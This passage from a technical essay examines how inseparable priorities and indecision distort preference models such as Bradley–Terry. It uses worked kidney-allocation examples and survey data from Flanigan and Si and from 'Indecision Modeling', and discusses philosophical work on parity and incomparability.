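5. Only the other priorities are left. Their weights no longer sum to 1, but scaling them all up by the same factor has the same effect on the answers as a change in β, the noise parameter.

Suppose a person has a weight of 0.9 on egalitarianism and 0.1 on favouring family, and a is their relative. Under the family priority, a rule's value is the share of goods that goes to relatives, so a's value exceeds b's by 0.5 in each question. The decisiveness is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and with β = 10 the person picks a 62% of the time.

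Someone who cares only about family but answers more erratically, with β = 1, has a decisiveness of 0.5 and also picks *a* 62% of the time. No number of questions about single goods can distinguish this person from the more consistent egalitarian.

The theorem covers any number of perfectly inseparable priorities and any of the usual noise curves, including those of Bradley–Terry and Thurstone. It also covers other ways of combining priorities, as long as adding one does not change how the others trade off. The proof requires only that the list of gaps be symmetric around zero, so the gaps can differ in size.

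If all the other priorities are perfectly separable, a standard fitting method that assumes separability, such as maximum likelihood with a Bradley–Terry model, will find a model that fits the answers perfectly but contains no egalitarianism. The researcher can't tell from the fit that anything is missing.

The same answers are compatible with any weight on egalitarianism of at least 0 but less than 1, so a cleverer method would not solve the problem either. (At exactly 1, there would be no other priorities and every answer would be a coin flip.) Active learning does not help because the cancellation happens in every question it could choose.

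This argument assumes that β is unknown. If the researcher knew that this person's β was 10, an answer rate of 62% would imply a weight of only 0.1 on family, and so a weight of 0.9 on something missing from the model. But researchers normally estimate β and the weights from the same answers, and repeating a question does not separate the two.

### The cost of the missing priority

A researcher who fits a separable model to this person's answers will conclude that the person cares only about family, and will recommend giving both goods to a. The weight error is |0 − 0.9| + |1 − 0.1| = 1.8, out of a maximum of 2. By the person's true weights, the rules have these values:

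| Rule | Egalitarian part | Family part | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab or ba | 0.9 × 1 | 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| aa | 0.9 × 0 | 0.1 × 1 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| bb | 0.9 × 0 | 0.1 × 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

The recommended rule has a regret of 0.85, almost as bad as the worst possible rule. In general, if the weight on family is ε, the recommended rule's regret is 1 − 3ε/2. The main text of Flanigan and Si's paper gives the worst rule's regret as 1 − ε, which would be 0.90 here, but the calculation in the appendix gives 1 − ε/2, or 0.95. The appendix is correct, and the difference does not affect the paper's conclusion.

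The more egalitarian the person is, the worse the recommended rule becomes. With a weight of 0.99 on egalitarianism, the regret is 0.985. However, the theorem describes what happens with unlimited answers. Such a person would pick *a* only about 51% of the time, and distinguishing that reliably from a coin flip would take roughly 6,000 answers, compared with about 64 for the person with a weight of 0.9. With fewer answers, a researcher might notice no clear preference for either recipient but still could not tell whether the person wants an even split or does not care who gets the goods.

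### When the gaps do not cancel

Exact cancellation requires symmetry, which real cases often lack. A priority can then affect the answers, but a separable model may misinterpret the effect.

Suppose the person's only priority is proportionality, with a target share of 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b. Under rule aa, a's share is 1 and b's is 0, so the value is −(0.4² + 0.4²) = −0.32. The value of bb is −0.72, and the values of ab and ba are both −0.02. With only two goods, the person therefore prefers that a and b get one each.

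Who should get the first good depends on who gets the second. If b gets the second, giving the first to a rather than b raises the value from −0.72 to −0.02, a gap of 0.7. If a gets the second, giving the first to b rather than a raises the value from −0.32 to −0.02, a gap of 0.3. Leaving a with nothing is the worse mistake, so the person chooses a whether they pool the gaps by averaging or by taking the largest. The same reasoning applies to the second good.

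A person who answers without noise therefore picks a both times. The researcher infers a simple preference for a and recommends giving a everything, with a regret of 0.30. Each answer is reasonable given what the person knows, but together they form a rule the person does not want. With ten equal goods, the target would be six for a and four for b. Averaging over all background rules would still favour a in every question, and the fitted rule would give a all ten.

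*The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* (2018) describes a similar paradox in referendums, where the overall result can match nobody's ballot when preferences are inseparable. Suppose three voters each want two of three projects built, and each votes against a different one. Every project wins two to one, so all three go ahead, although nobody voted for that.

How much damage inseparability does depends on the details. With two goods, the same proportionality formula can fall into any of three categories:

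| Priority | Gap of a over b if b gets the other good | Gap if a gets the other good | Type | Rule fitted to the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family, with a as the relative | +0.5 | +0.5 | Perfectly separable | aa, the best rule |
| Proportionality, target 0.8 for a | +1.1 | +0.1 | Separable | aa, the best rule |
| Proportionality, target 0.6 for a | +0.7 | −0.3 | Inseparable | aa, regret 0.30 |
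| Proportionality, target 0.5 for a | +0.5 | −0.5 | Perfectly inseparable | None, since every answer is a coin flip |

Asymmetry can also help. Suppose the first good is worth 1 to a but only 0.2 to b, and the second is worth 0.2 to a and 1 to b. An egalitarian who averages the gaps will give the first good to a and the second to b. This is the best rule, and a separable model will reproduce it. Flanigan and Si's examples prove that separable models can go badly wrong, but not how often this happens in real allocation problems. That would depend on how strongly the features of each case already point towards the pattern people want. For example, someone who worries about patients being left behind can express part of that concern through a feature such as years on the waiting list.

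### How it can look like inconsistency

People's answers often do not fit any model in the class the researcher chose. Flanigan and Si suggest that inseparable priorities may be one reason. Whether these priorities cause a visible misfit depends on how people pool the gaps.

If they average them, there is never any misfit. The average gap between y and y' is the difference between two averages: the average value with y in this case and the average value with y'. These averages work just like scores. A model that allows a separate score for every option in every case will therefore fit perfectly, however inseparable the priorities are. (A linear model with a few features may still fit badly, but so it may for many other reasons.)

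Other ways of pooling can produce answers that no set of scores explains. Take a food bank coordinator who wants three charities, A, B and C, to take turns in that order. For each possible recipient of the previous delivery, the charity whose turn it is gets a value of 2, the one after it gets 1, and the one that has just had a delivery gets 0:

| Previous delivery | Value of choosing A | Value of choosing B | Value of choosing C |
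|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The researcher asks about the next delivery without mentioning the previous one, so the coordinator goes by the median gap. Between A and B, the gaps are +1, −2 and +1, so the coordinator picks A. By the same calculation, they pick B over C and C over A. No scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so a Bradley–Terry model would give all three charities the same score and treat the pattern as noise. The coordinator's policy is coherent, but it depends on the previous delivery, which the questions leave out.

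A person's answers can also seem inconsistent if their assumptions about other cases change between questions. Someone who gave one kidney to a patient with dependents may feel that the next should go to a patient without them. If the researcher then repeats an earlier question, the person may answer differently even though their priorities have not changed.

Existing studies of repeated questions do not settle whether this happens. Boerstler and colleagues tested whether the stability of an answer was related to response time, the number of features that differed between the patients, or how difficult the participant found the choice. None of these concerns what participants assumed about other kidneys. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) repeated six kidney scenarios twice within each session, over five sessions for participants who completed the study. A researcher could in principle use data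 like these to check whether people become less likely to favour patients with dependents after they have just done so several times.

People may also answer inconsistently because they are still forming their views. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about kidney allocation, four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while reasoning about it. Two of them changed their minds about the relevance of dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Four participants said they needed more information, which might change their initial judgment. Inconsistent answers are therefore weak evidence of inseparable priorities.

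### Do people treat all background rules alike?

The erasure theorem assumes that all background rules count equally. Taken literally, this is implausible, because even two recipients and ten goods allow 1,024 rules, and nobody considers them all before answering. People are more likely to picture one or two familiar patterns.

Suppose the person with weights of 0.9 on egalitarianism and 0.1 on family pictures the current policy when they answer. The gaps then come from that policy alone and no longer cancel. With β = 10, the person's answers are almost free of noise, and this is what the researcher learns from a model with separate scores for each case:

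| Current policy | Answer for first good | Answer for second good | Fitted rule | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both goods go to b | a | a | aa | 0.85 |
| Both goods go to a | b | b | bb | 0.95 |
| First good to a, second to b | a | b | ab | 0 |

If the current policy is unequal, the person tries to correct it in every answer. The researcher mistakes the correction for a permanent preference and recommends a rule that is just as unequal in the opposite direction. When both goods currently go to a, the fitted rule is the worst one available. Egalitarianism now strongly affects the answers, but this makes the researcher more confident in the recommendation without improving it. The answers lead back to a fair rule only when the current policy is fair.

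Memory of earlier answers also breaks the assumption, because an egalitarian who keeps track of them will alternate between a and b. A standard model ignores the order of the answers, so it estimates from the even split that the person has no preference. But the order is informative, because 20 coin flips would alternate perfectly only about once in 500,000 tries. A researcher who looked at the sequence could detect a concern for balance that, by the theorem, is undetectable when people treat all background rules alike.

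Others may judge each case without thinking about the rest. Economists call this *narrow bracketing*, as opposed to *broad bracketing*, where people consider several decisions together. In the experiments in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), 40 to 43% of subjects passed the tests for narrow bracketing, and only 0 to 15% passed the tests for broad bracketing. Broad bracketing was more common in a shopping task, where the experimenters told subjects what to value, than in a task about allocation between people, where subjects relied on their own preferences. A notable minority fitted neither description.

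These experiments did not ask people to design a policy, so they are only indirect evidence about how people answer preference questions. They suggest that erasure can occur even if nobody weighs every possible rule. A narrow bracketer who is asked about a single indivisible good, without being told who has received what, has no egalitarian reason to choose either person. Their egalitarianism therefore disappears from their answers, as it does in the theorem, though they can still care about equality when they see the results of the whole rule.

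The theorem also assumes that people are never undecided, so even the slightest difference in evidence counts as a reason to choose. This assumption hides a difference between ways of pooling. If the egalitarian with a weight of 0.1 on family averages the gaps, the evidence is 0.05 for a and 0 for b. Taking the largest gap instead gives 0.95 for a and 0.90 for b. The difference is 0.05 in both cases, so the forced answers have the same probabilities. But averaging gives almost no reason to choose either recipient, while taking the largest gap gives strong reasons for both.

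## What it means to be unable to decide

If "cannot decide" had been an allowed answer, the egalitarian from the previous section might have given it both when they had almost no reason to choose either recipient and when they had strong reasons to choose each. A researcher can learn from this answer only with a model of what leads to it, and people have several quite different reasons for not choosing.

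### Reasons for not choosing

Sometimes the options are nearly equal. Suppose two kidney patients are alike except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. Someone who thinks one extra drink hardly matters may prefer to flip a coin.

There can also be strong reasons for both options. Flanigan and Si quote a participant in the kidney interviews who had to choose between a patient who would gain 10 years of life and had one dependent, and a patient who would gain 20 years and had no dependents. The participant reasoned that if the dependent was a child, those 10 years could mean that the patient left behind a young adult instead of a child. The participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

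In other cases both options are too bad to choose. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard orders a mother to choose which of her two children he will kill, and threatens to kill both if she refuses. Both options can also be too good to give up, as when two parents of young children would each gain 20 years from the same kidney. *Indecision Modeling* cites research finding that people reject options that fall too far short of an ideal, and that they often avoid choosing between two highly valued options to manage negative emotions.

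Some options are so different in kind that no ranking seems right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem equally good either.

Finally, a person may have an opinion and refuse to act on it. Someone might think patient A has the stronger claim to the kidney but feel they have no right to decide who lives. Moral psychologists describe this as not wanting to "play god". The person would rather leave the responsibility to someone else or settle the choice with a coin toss.

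These reasons can overlap, and the wording of the undecided answer can affect who chooses it. A person who thinks two patients with serious claims deserve equal chances may choose "flip a coin" with complete conviction, but might not choose "cannot decide", because they have decided on a lottery.

### Equality, parity and small improvements

If the two careers in Raz's example were exactly equal in value, a slightly improved legal career, say one with a little more pay, would have to be better than the musical one. But a small pay rise does not seem to make the legal career the better of the two, so the original careers were not equal. Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*.

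A researcher can run the same test on patients A and B from the earlier example. Patient A would gain 18 years and has one dependent, while patient B would gain 8 years and has four. If a person is undecided between them, the researcher raises A's gain to 19 years and asks again. Someone who saw the two patients as exactly equal should now pick A.

Philosophers disagree about how the options are related if the person is still undecided. One view is that they are *incomparable*, meaning that no positive value relation holds between them. Ruth Chang argues in *The possibility of parity* (2002) that they can instead be *on a par*, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good.

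Chang argues that such options are still comparable. Mozart was clearly more creative than a talentless sculptor, so those two can be compared. A series of sculptors, each slightly better than the one before, could lead from the talentless one to Michelangelo. Chang argues that no single small step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. This argument has the same form as the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap into something else, so critics can ask whether it relies on vagueness.

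The distinction between parity and incomparability affects which choices a person can justify. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (2005), Chang finds it plausible that no choice between incomparable options is justified, whereas a person can still reason about options on a par. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she argues that typical hard choices are hard because the options are on a par. But survey answers cannot distinguish the two relations. Chang makes a similar point against Joshua Gert, who proposed to define two options as on a par when it is no mistake to pick either, even after one of them is slightly improved. She replies that this is also true of incomparable options.

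*The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the test cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness in the meaning of "better than", and Chang accepts that the test alone is consistent with vagueness. In the kidney example, vagueness could produce the same result as incomparability if a person's weight on years had no exact value but lay somewhere between 0.5 and 0.6. A scores higher than B only if the weight is above 0.545. An extra year for A lowers that cut-off to 0.522, which is still inside the range, so the person would remain undecided.

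Gert suggests representing such cases by giving each option a range of values instead of a single number. One option is better only if its whole range lies above the other's. If the weight on years ranges from 0.5 to 0.6, A's score ranges from 0.55 to 0.62 and B's from 0.56 to 0.60, so neither is better. Chang argues that Gert's rule violates basic axioms of comparison. Under certain assumptions, only one other rule for ranges could allow for parity, and she has doubts about that one too.

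Someone who ignores differences of a year or less also stays undecided after a small improvement. The test therefore rules out exact equality but cannot show which of the other explanations is correct.

### Ties in the Bradley–Terry model

Statisticians have long treated undecided answers as ties. Rao and Kupper (1967), in *Ties in Paired-Comparison Experiments*, assume that people declare a tie unless the difference they perceive exceeds a threshold. In the older notation, where each option has a positive strength p, their model is

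P(a over b) = p_a / (p_a + θ × p_b)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) × p_a × p_b / ((p_a + θ × p_b) × (θ × p_a + p_b))

Swapping a and b gives the probability of choosing b. The parameter θ is at least 1. When θ = 1, there are no ties and the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

Davidson (1970), in *On Extending the Bradley-Terry Model to Accommodate Ties in Paired Comparison Experiments*, instead adds a third term to the denominator:

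P(a over b) = p_a / (p_a + p_b + ν × √(p_a × p_b))

P(tie) = ν × √(p_a × p_b) / (p_a + p_b + ν × √(p_a × p_b))

Here ν is at least 0, and larger values make ties more common. Setting θ = 2 and ν = 1 makes both models predict a tie a third of the time when the options have equal scores. With β = 10, they then differ as follows:

| Score difference | Chance of a tie, Rao–Kupper | Chance of a tie, Davidson |
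|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.06 | 31% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 8% |

The models also make different predictions about the answers that are not ties. In Davidson's model, ties leave the odds between a and b unchanged, so a researcher who drops the ties is left with ordinary Bradley–Terry answers. For patients A and B, 65% of the remaining answers would favour A, the same as in a forced choice. In the Rao–Kupper model with θ = 2, 69% would, because the threshold removes a larger share of the answers for the weaker option.

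In both models the chance of a tie depends only on the score difference, so every undecided answer counts as a sign that the two patients are nearly equal in score. A patient E who would gain 10 years and has four dependents is at (0.5, 0.8) on the scales used earlier and scores 0.62, the same as A. Both models therefore predict as many ties between E and B, who differ only by two years of life gained, as between A and B, who differ greatly on both features.

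### Five scoring models

*Indecision Modeling* proposes five models based on different reasons for indecision. In these models, a person assigns a score to each of three answers (option i, option j and undecided), random noise changes each score, and the person chooses the answer with the highest result. With the usual noise distribution, the probability of choosing an answer with score S is e^S divided by the sum of the exponentials of all three scores.

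In the table, u is an option's utility, d is the absolute difference between the two options' utilities, and λ is a threshold that varies by person. The last two columns leave out noise.

| Model | Score for choosing i | Score for staying undecided | When the person is undecided | Undecided between A and B if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | u(i) − u(j) | λ | The utilities are close: d < λ | λ > 0.06 |
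| Max-δ | u(i) − u(j) | 2d − λ | The utilities are far apart: d > λ | λ < 0.06 |
| Min-U | u(i) | λ | Both utilities are below λ | λ > 0.62 |
| Max-U | u(i) | 2 × lower utility − λ | Both utilities are high: lower utility > λ + d | λ < 0.50 |
| Dom | i's smallest lead over j on any feature | λ | Neither option leads by λ or more on every feature | λ > −0.24 |

The paper's verbal description of Max-U differs slightly from its formula. The paper describes the person as undecided when both utilities exceed λ, but the formula requires the lower utility to exceed λ by more than the gap between the two utilities.

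Min-δ represents indecision between nearly equal options, Min-U between options that are both too bad, and Max-U between options that are both too good. Dom represents conflict, where each option has some advantage over the other. Max-δ predicts indecision when one option is much better, which seems odd, and the paper includes it for completeness. However, a person who wanted to give a disadvantaged patient a fair chance might behave this way. None of the five directly represents a refusal to play god.

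Min-δ is Davidson's model in another notation, with p = e^(2u) and ν = e^λ. So even with a threshold of zero, noise can produce undecided answers. At λ = 0, a person with equal utilities for the two options is undecided a third of the time. The paper also links this model to Chang's idea of parity, but Chang does not use "parity" to mean a difference too small to notice.

Four of the models use only the two overall utilities, so they cannot distinguish the choice between A and B from the choice between E and B. Dom can because it compares the options on each feature separately. A's smallest weighted lead over B is −0.24, on dependents, while E's is 0. Someone with λ = −0.1 would be undecided between A and B but would choose E over B.

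However, Dom depends only on the feature on which an option does worst. At λ = 0, a tiny drawback counts as much as a serious one, so a person would be undecided between a patient with 20 years to gain and no dependents and a patient with no years to gain and one dependent. *Indecision Modeling* also fits all five models to people's answers, and the next section discusses those fits.

### Adding up the evidence for each option

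Flanigan and Si use the size of every advantage and keep separate totals for the two options. In the kidney example, A is ahead by 0.5 on years, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of evidence for A. B is ahead by 0.6 on dependents, which gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 of evidence for B. The decisiveness is the difference between the totals, here 0.06, and the *valence* is their sum, here 0.54.

The model then applies two thresholds, τ_r for valence and τ_κ for decisiveness:

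1. If the valence is below τ_r, the person is indifferent.
2. Otherwise, if the size of the decisiveness is less than τ_κ × valence, the person is conflicted.
3. Otherwise, the person favours the option with more evidence.

The valence threshold can be anywhere from 0 to 2 and the decisiveness threshold from 0 to 1. In one set of simulations, Flanigan and Si set both to 0.25. With a decisiveness threshold of τ_κ = 0.25, an option needs at least 62.5% of the total evidence to win. A has 0.30 out of 0.54, or about 56%, so the person is conflicted.

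Patient F, at (0.5, 0.7), would gain two more years than B and has half a dependent fewer (perhaps a relative who relies on the patient only part of the time), a difference of 0.1 on each feature. Patient G, at (0.3, 0.4), would gain 6 years and has two dependents.

| Pair | Evidence | Valence | Decisiveness | Decisiveness ÷ valence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.30 and 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.11 | Conflict |
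| E and B | 0.06 and 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1 | Indifference |
| F and B | 0.06 and 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | Indifference |
| A and G | 0.36 and 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.64 | Choose A |

The choices between A and B and between E and B have the same decisiveness but different valences. Valence also distinguishes the two versions of the egalitarian from the previous section. Evidence of 0.05 against 0 gives indifference, and evidence of 0.95 against 0.90 gives conflict.

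Flanigan and Si relate their separate totals to a psychological theory by John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson, in which positive and negative evaluations lie on two different scales. A person can therefore feel strongly both ways, or feel little either way.

When answers are noisy and the valence is above its threshold, the probabilities are

P(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (decisiveness − τ_κ × valence)))

P(y') = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (−decisiveness − τ_κ × valence)))

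and the remaining probability goes to "conflicted". With β = 10, the person picks A 32% of the time and B 12% of the time, and reports conflict 55% of the time. These are the Rao–Kupper formulas with θ = e^(β × τ_κ × valence). Flanigan and Si's model therefore differs from a standard tie model in that the threshold for choosing rises with the valence. The same lead of 0.06 is less likely to settle a question when more is at stake.

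In Flanigan and Si's model, noise does not affect the boundary of indifference. A person whose valence is just below τ_r always reports indifference, which real people are unlikely to do. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that one could add noise in other ways.

A τ_r of 0.25 is also rather high for this example. If two patients have the same number of dependents, the person reports indifference unless one patient would gain at least 8.3 more years of life than the other. Few people would consider an eight-year difference unimportant when everything else is equal. The right threshold, like the weights, depends on the scales of the features.

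Small improvements do not distinguish the two kinds of indecision in this model, because both persist when one patient gains an extra year. Scaling all the differences together works better. If both differences between A and B shrink to a third of their size, the valence falls to 0.18 and conflict turns into indifference. If the difference between E and B grows from two years to ten, indifference turns into a clear choice of E. Enlarging the differences in a conflict does not resolve it, because decisiveness and valence grow by the same factor.

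### Why a single score leaves no room for indecision

Flanigan and Si prove that models with one score per option, including Bradley–Terry and Thurstone, are exactly the special case of their model in which every priority is perfectly separable and both thresholds are zero.

The proof that a priority model of this kind reduces to a score model has three steps:

1. Each priority has one fixed gap in each question. A positive gap adds to the evidence for y, and a negative gap adds to the evidence for y'. Subtracting one total from the other leaves the weighted sum of the gaps.
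2. To get scores, take any background rule. The score of an option is the weighted value of that rule with the option put in place for the case in question. The difference between two scores is then the same weighted sum of gaps.
3. With τ_r = 0, the valence is never below its threshold, and with τ_κ = 0, the decisiveness is never too small. The person always chooses, with a probability that depends only on the score difference.

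Conversely, given any set of scores, we can define a single priority under which a rule's value is the sum of the scores of all its decisions. This priority is perfectly separable, and its gaps are the score differences. Because it is the only priority, there can be no conflict between priorities.

The two models agree on the best rule as well as the answers. Any rule can be turned into another by changing its decisions one case at a time. Under perfect separability, each change adds the same amount to the rule's value, whatever happens in the other cases. A rule's value is therefore a constant plus a sum of scores, so both models favour the same rule.

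Many other pairs of totals have the same difference as 0.30 and 0.24. With zero thresholds, the person's answers depend only on this difference. With higher thresholds, whether the person can choose at all also depends on the totals themselves.

A researcher cannot use the theorem to check the two assumptions by seeing how well a score model fits, because score models can also fit forced answers that come from inseparable priorities. And if the only allowed answers are y and y', the data contain no undecided answers that could contradict the zero thresholds.

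### What the account leaves out

Flanigan and Si's model assumes that people can in principle trade any priority against any other. Psychologists have found that some people hold *protected values*, which they refuse to trade at all. Philip Tetlock's work on taboo trade-offs describes people who consider it wrong even to think about certain exchanges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes James Griffin's related idea of *trumping*, in which any amount of one value, however small, is worth more than any amount of another.

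Weights are a poor way to represent a refusal to trade one value for another. Suppose a person will not accept any added risk to a living kidney donor, whatever the benefit to the recipient, and a researcher represents this with a weight of 0.9 on the donor's safety and 0.1 on the recipient's years. One operation is slightly riskier for the donor, by 0.05 on the safety scale, but gives the recipient 20 more years. The evidence is 0.045 for the safer operation and 0.10 for the riskier one, so a forced-choice model predicts that the person will usually pick the option they find unacceptable. With both thresholds at 0.25, the model instead classifies the person as indifferent.

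Flanigan and Si note that extreme weights can imitate a strict order of priorities if differences on the more important priority are never extremely small. In this example, if the smallest possible difference in safety is 0.05, the weight on years has to be below about 0.048. But with a weight that low, the person would appear indifferent between a recipient with 20 years to gain and one with none when the two operations are equally safe. Another option is to treat the refusal as a feature of how the person answers, but Flanigan and Si point out that this makes it mere behaviour and not part of what the person values.

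The model also uses only differences between options, so it cannot capture cases where both options are too bad or both are too good. Suppose Sophie has a single priority, to protect her family. Either choice saves one child, so the gap and the valence are zero and the model classifies her as indifferent. This puts her in the same category as Flanigan and Si's own example of indifference, in which a runaway trolley must hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If the researcher instead lists each child's safety as a separate priority with a weight of 0.5, each side has evidence of 0.5 and the model classifies her as conflicted. The classification can therefore depend on how the researcher divides up the priorities.

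Another missing reason is unwillingness to take responsibility. A person who does not want to be responsible for choosing between patients may decline to choose even when the evidence strongly favours one of them. A researcher who treats that answer as a sign of conflict will wrongly conclude that the evidence was balanced and adjust the weights to fit. Asking people why they did not choose would help avoid this mistake.

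Giving the kidney to B has a regret of 0.06 under the weighted sum, but if Chang is right and the two patients are on a par, neither choice is better and the person has lost nothing. Flanigan and Si use the weighted sum to measure how well a method learns, and explicitly do not claim that the rule with the highest sum is the one the person most prefers.

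## How people answer when they may decline to choose

Most preference surveys don't let people decline to choose, so there is little data on how they would use that option. *Indecision Modeling* tested this directly with a kidney survey in which only one of two groups could answer "flip a coin". That group gave this answer about 30% of the time, often on questions where the group that had to choose had a clear favourite.

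### The same questions with and without a coin

The participants lived in the United States and did paid online tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each of 15 questions described two patients who needed a kidney, giving their age, alcohol consumption and number of child dependents. The instructions explained that a transplant almost always succeeds and that a patient who stays on dialysis will probably die within a year. One group of 62 could pick either patient or answer "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney". The other 60 participants had to pick a patient. Everyone saw the same pairs in the same order.

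Call the patient with more votes in each pair the majority patient and the other the minority patient. Both groups favoured the same patient in all 15 pairs, but by different margins:

| Format | Majority patient | Minority patient | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 751 | 149 | 83% |
| Coin allowed, 275 undecided answers dropped | 581 | 74 | 89% |
| Coin allowed, 275 undecided answers split evenly | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77% |

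(The paper's appendix gives the group sizes as 60 and 59, but the totals of 930 and 900 answers fit only 62 and 60.)

If hesitant people, when forced to choose, favoured the majority patient as often as everyone else, dropping the undecided answers would reproduce the forced result. If they picked at random, splitting those answers evenly between the two patients would reproduce it. The forced result lies between the two, and the researchers reject both assumptions (both p < 0.01). However, their chi-squared tests treat every answer as independent, although each person gave 15. If similarity among each person's answers doubles the variance of the totals, the p-values rise to about 0.04 for dropping and 0.02 for splitting.

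If the two groups are comparable, the totals also show roughly what the undecided people would have picked under pressure:

1. The forced group picked the majority patient in 83.4% of its answers. At that rate, the coin group would have done so in 776 of its 930 answers.
2. It picked the majority patient 581 times without any pressure, which leaves 195.
3. Those 195 must come from the 275 undecided answers, and 195/275 is 71%.

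Hesitant people would therefore have split about 71 to 29, so their forced answers carry some signal. But the signal is weaker than in the answers people gave freely, which favoured the majority patient 89% of the time. The 71% estimate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way if all answers are independent, and a wider one if they are not.

*Indecision Modeling* includes a model of how a hesitant person answers when forced to choose. The person either redraws from their own distribution of answers until they get a patient, or picks a patient at random. Matching these totals with the model requires about 54% redrawing and 46% random picking, because 0.54 × 89% + 0.46 × 50% is 71%. This calculation treats all 15 questions as one average question, so it gives only a rough idea of how any one person behaves.

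The totals also provide a test of the tie models from the previous section. Davidson's model predicts 89% for the forced group, the same share that dropping the ties gives. The Rao–Kupper model, fitted to the coin group's totals, predicts 81%, which is much closer to the observed 83%.

### Hesitation over clear favourites

In both tie models, people are undecided when the options are close. The questions that divided the forced group most evenly should then have attracted the most coin flips, but they did not. Across the 15 questions, the correlation between the forced group's majority share and the number of coin flips is almost exactly zero. (For the first question, the paper's table lists 2 coin flips, but only 26 makes the row add up to 62 people and the column to 275.)

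Part of the explanation is that a group can be divided even when none of its members are undecided. On two questions the forced group split about 70 to 30, yet only 9 of the 62 people in the coin group flipped. Most people in the coin group seem to have had a definite opinion but disagreed with each other.

The opposite pattern is harder for the tie models to explain. The table shows the five questions with at least 25 coin flips, and its last column repeats the calculation above for each one. These figures are imprecise, with standard errors of roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

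| Question | Coin flips, out of 62 | Majority share when forced | Estimated share of undecided people who would pick the majority patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 63% | 32% |
| 5 | 25 | 85% | 63% |
| 9 | 25 | 72% | 62% |
| 10 | 35 | 90% | 97% |
| 13 | 29 | 92% | 96% |

On question 10, more than half of the coin group declined to choose, while 90% of the forced group picked the same patient. The Rao–Kupper model, fitted to the coin group's answers to this question, predicts that only 71% would do so. So although the model matches the overall totals well, it makes large errors on single questions.

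The researchers describe the same pattern for the earlier pair of patients, who differ only in whether they have three or four drinks a week. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but most preferred to flip a coin when that was an option.

People can apparently agree on which patient a difference favors and still think it is too small to decide who lives. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this, because it predicts nearly random answers when a difference barely matters. Under the model, a 90% majority implies a large score difference. At β = 10 that difference is 0.22, equivalent to about seven extra years of life on the scales of the earlier kidney example. The researchers suggest that forced questions may therefore be biased against people who drink more than average.

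On question 1, by contrast, most undecided people would have picked the minority patient, so counting them as weak supporters of the majority patient would be a mistake. Participants saw this question first, and some may still have been working out how to weigh the features. Any single rule for converting coin flips into votes would be wrong for either question 1 or question 10.

These results do not show how many people would have answered "cannot decide", since some may have chosen the coin as a fair lottery, as the researchers note.

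### Fitting models to individual people

The second survey in *Indecision Modeling* collected enough answers to fit a separate model to each person. Every participant answered 40 questions about randomly generated patients, who were 25 to 70 years old and had up to two dependents and one to five drinks. The researchers recruited 150 people who were allowed to flip a coin and then 153 who were not. After they excluded people who failed attention checks, 132 remained in each group.

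A fifth of the coin group, 26 people, never used the coin. The researchers left them out of the model fitting because their answers were no help in distinguishing between explanations of indecision. For everyone else, they fitted each model to 20 answers and tested it on the other 20.

They compared the five indecision models from the previous section with a standard logit model (the Bradley–Terry type), a small neural network and random guessing. The percentages below, derived from the paper's median log-likelihoods, show the typical probability each model gave to a participant's actual test answers. Guessing would score about 33% with three possible answers and 50% with two.

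| Model | Best for, out of 106 people with the coin | Typical probability | Best for, out of 132 forced people | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ: options too close | 29 | 43% | 26 | 63% |
| Max-δ: options too far apart | 11 | 41% | 31 | 63% |
| Min-U: both too bad | 8 | 41% | 1 | 57% |
| Max-U: both too good | 22 | 44% | 1 | 58% |
| Dom: neither better on every feature | 0 | 39% | 2 | 56% |
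| Logit | 5 | 41% | 4 | 58% |
| Neural network | 30 | 32% | 61 | 61% |
| Random | 1 | 33% | 6 | 50% |

No single model performed best for most people in either group. The researchers conclude that different people are undecided for different reasons, and that indifference between similar options is only one of them.

These fits are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may well be right. With 20 test answers, the typical gap between Min-δ and logit in the coin group corresponds to a likelihood ratio of less than 3. With gaps this small, the wrong model can easily rank first for an individual. The researchers also fitted each model by trying 1,000 random sets of parameters in the coin group and 5,000 in the forced group, which adds further error.

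They also conclude that indecision models describe people better than standard logit even when people have to choose. In the table, Min-δ and Max-δ reach 63% in the forced group and logit only 58%, but this is probably because the δ models could represent preferences up to twice as strong. The search limited every weight to between −1 and 1. Both δ models score each patient by their utility lead over the other, so the two scores differ by twice the utility difference, while in the logit model they differ by the utility difference itself.

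If many participants had preferences stronger than the logit model could express, the δ models would outperform it even if nobody was undecided. The results fit this explanation. Min-δ and Max-δ make opposite assumptions about indecision, yet they do equally well in the forced group. Min-U and Max-U, which lack the doubled difference, do about as badly as logit. Refitting the logit model with a wider range of weights would show whether this explanation is right.

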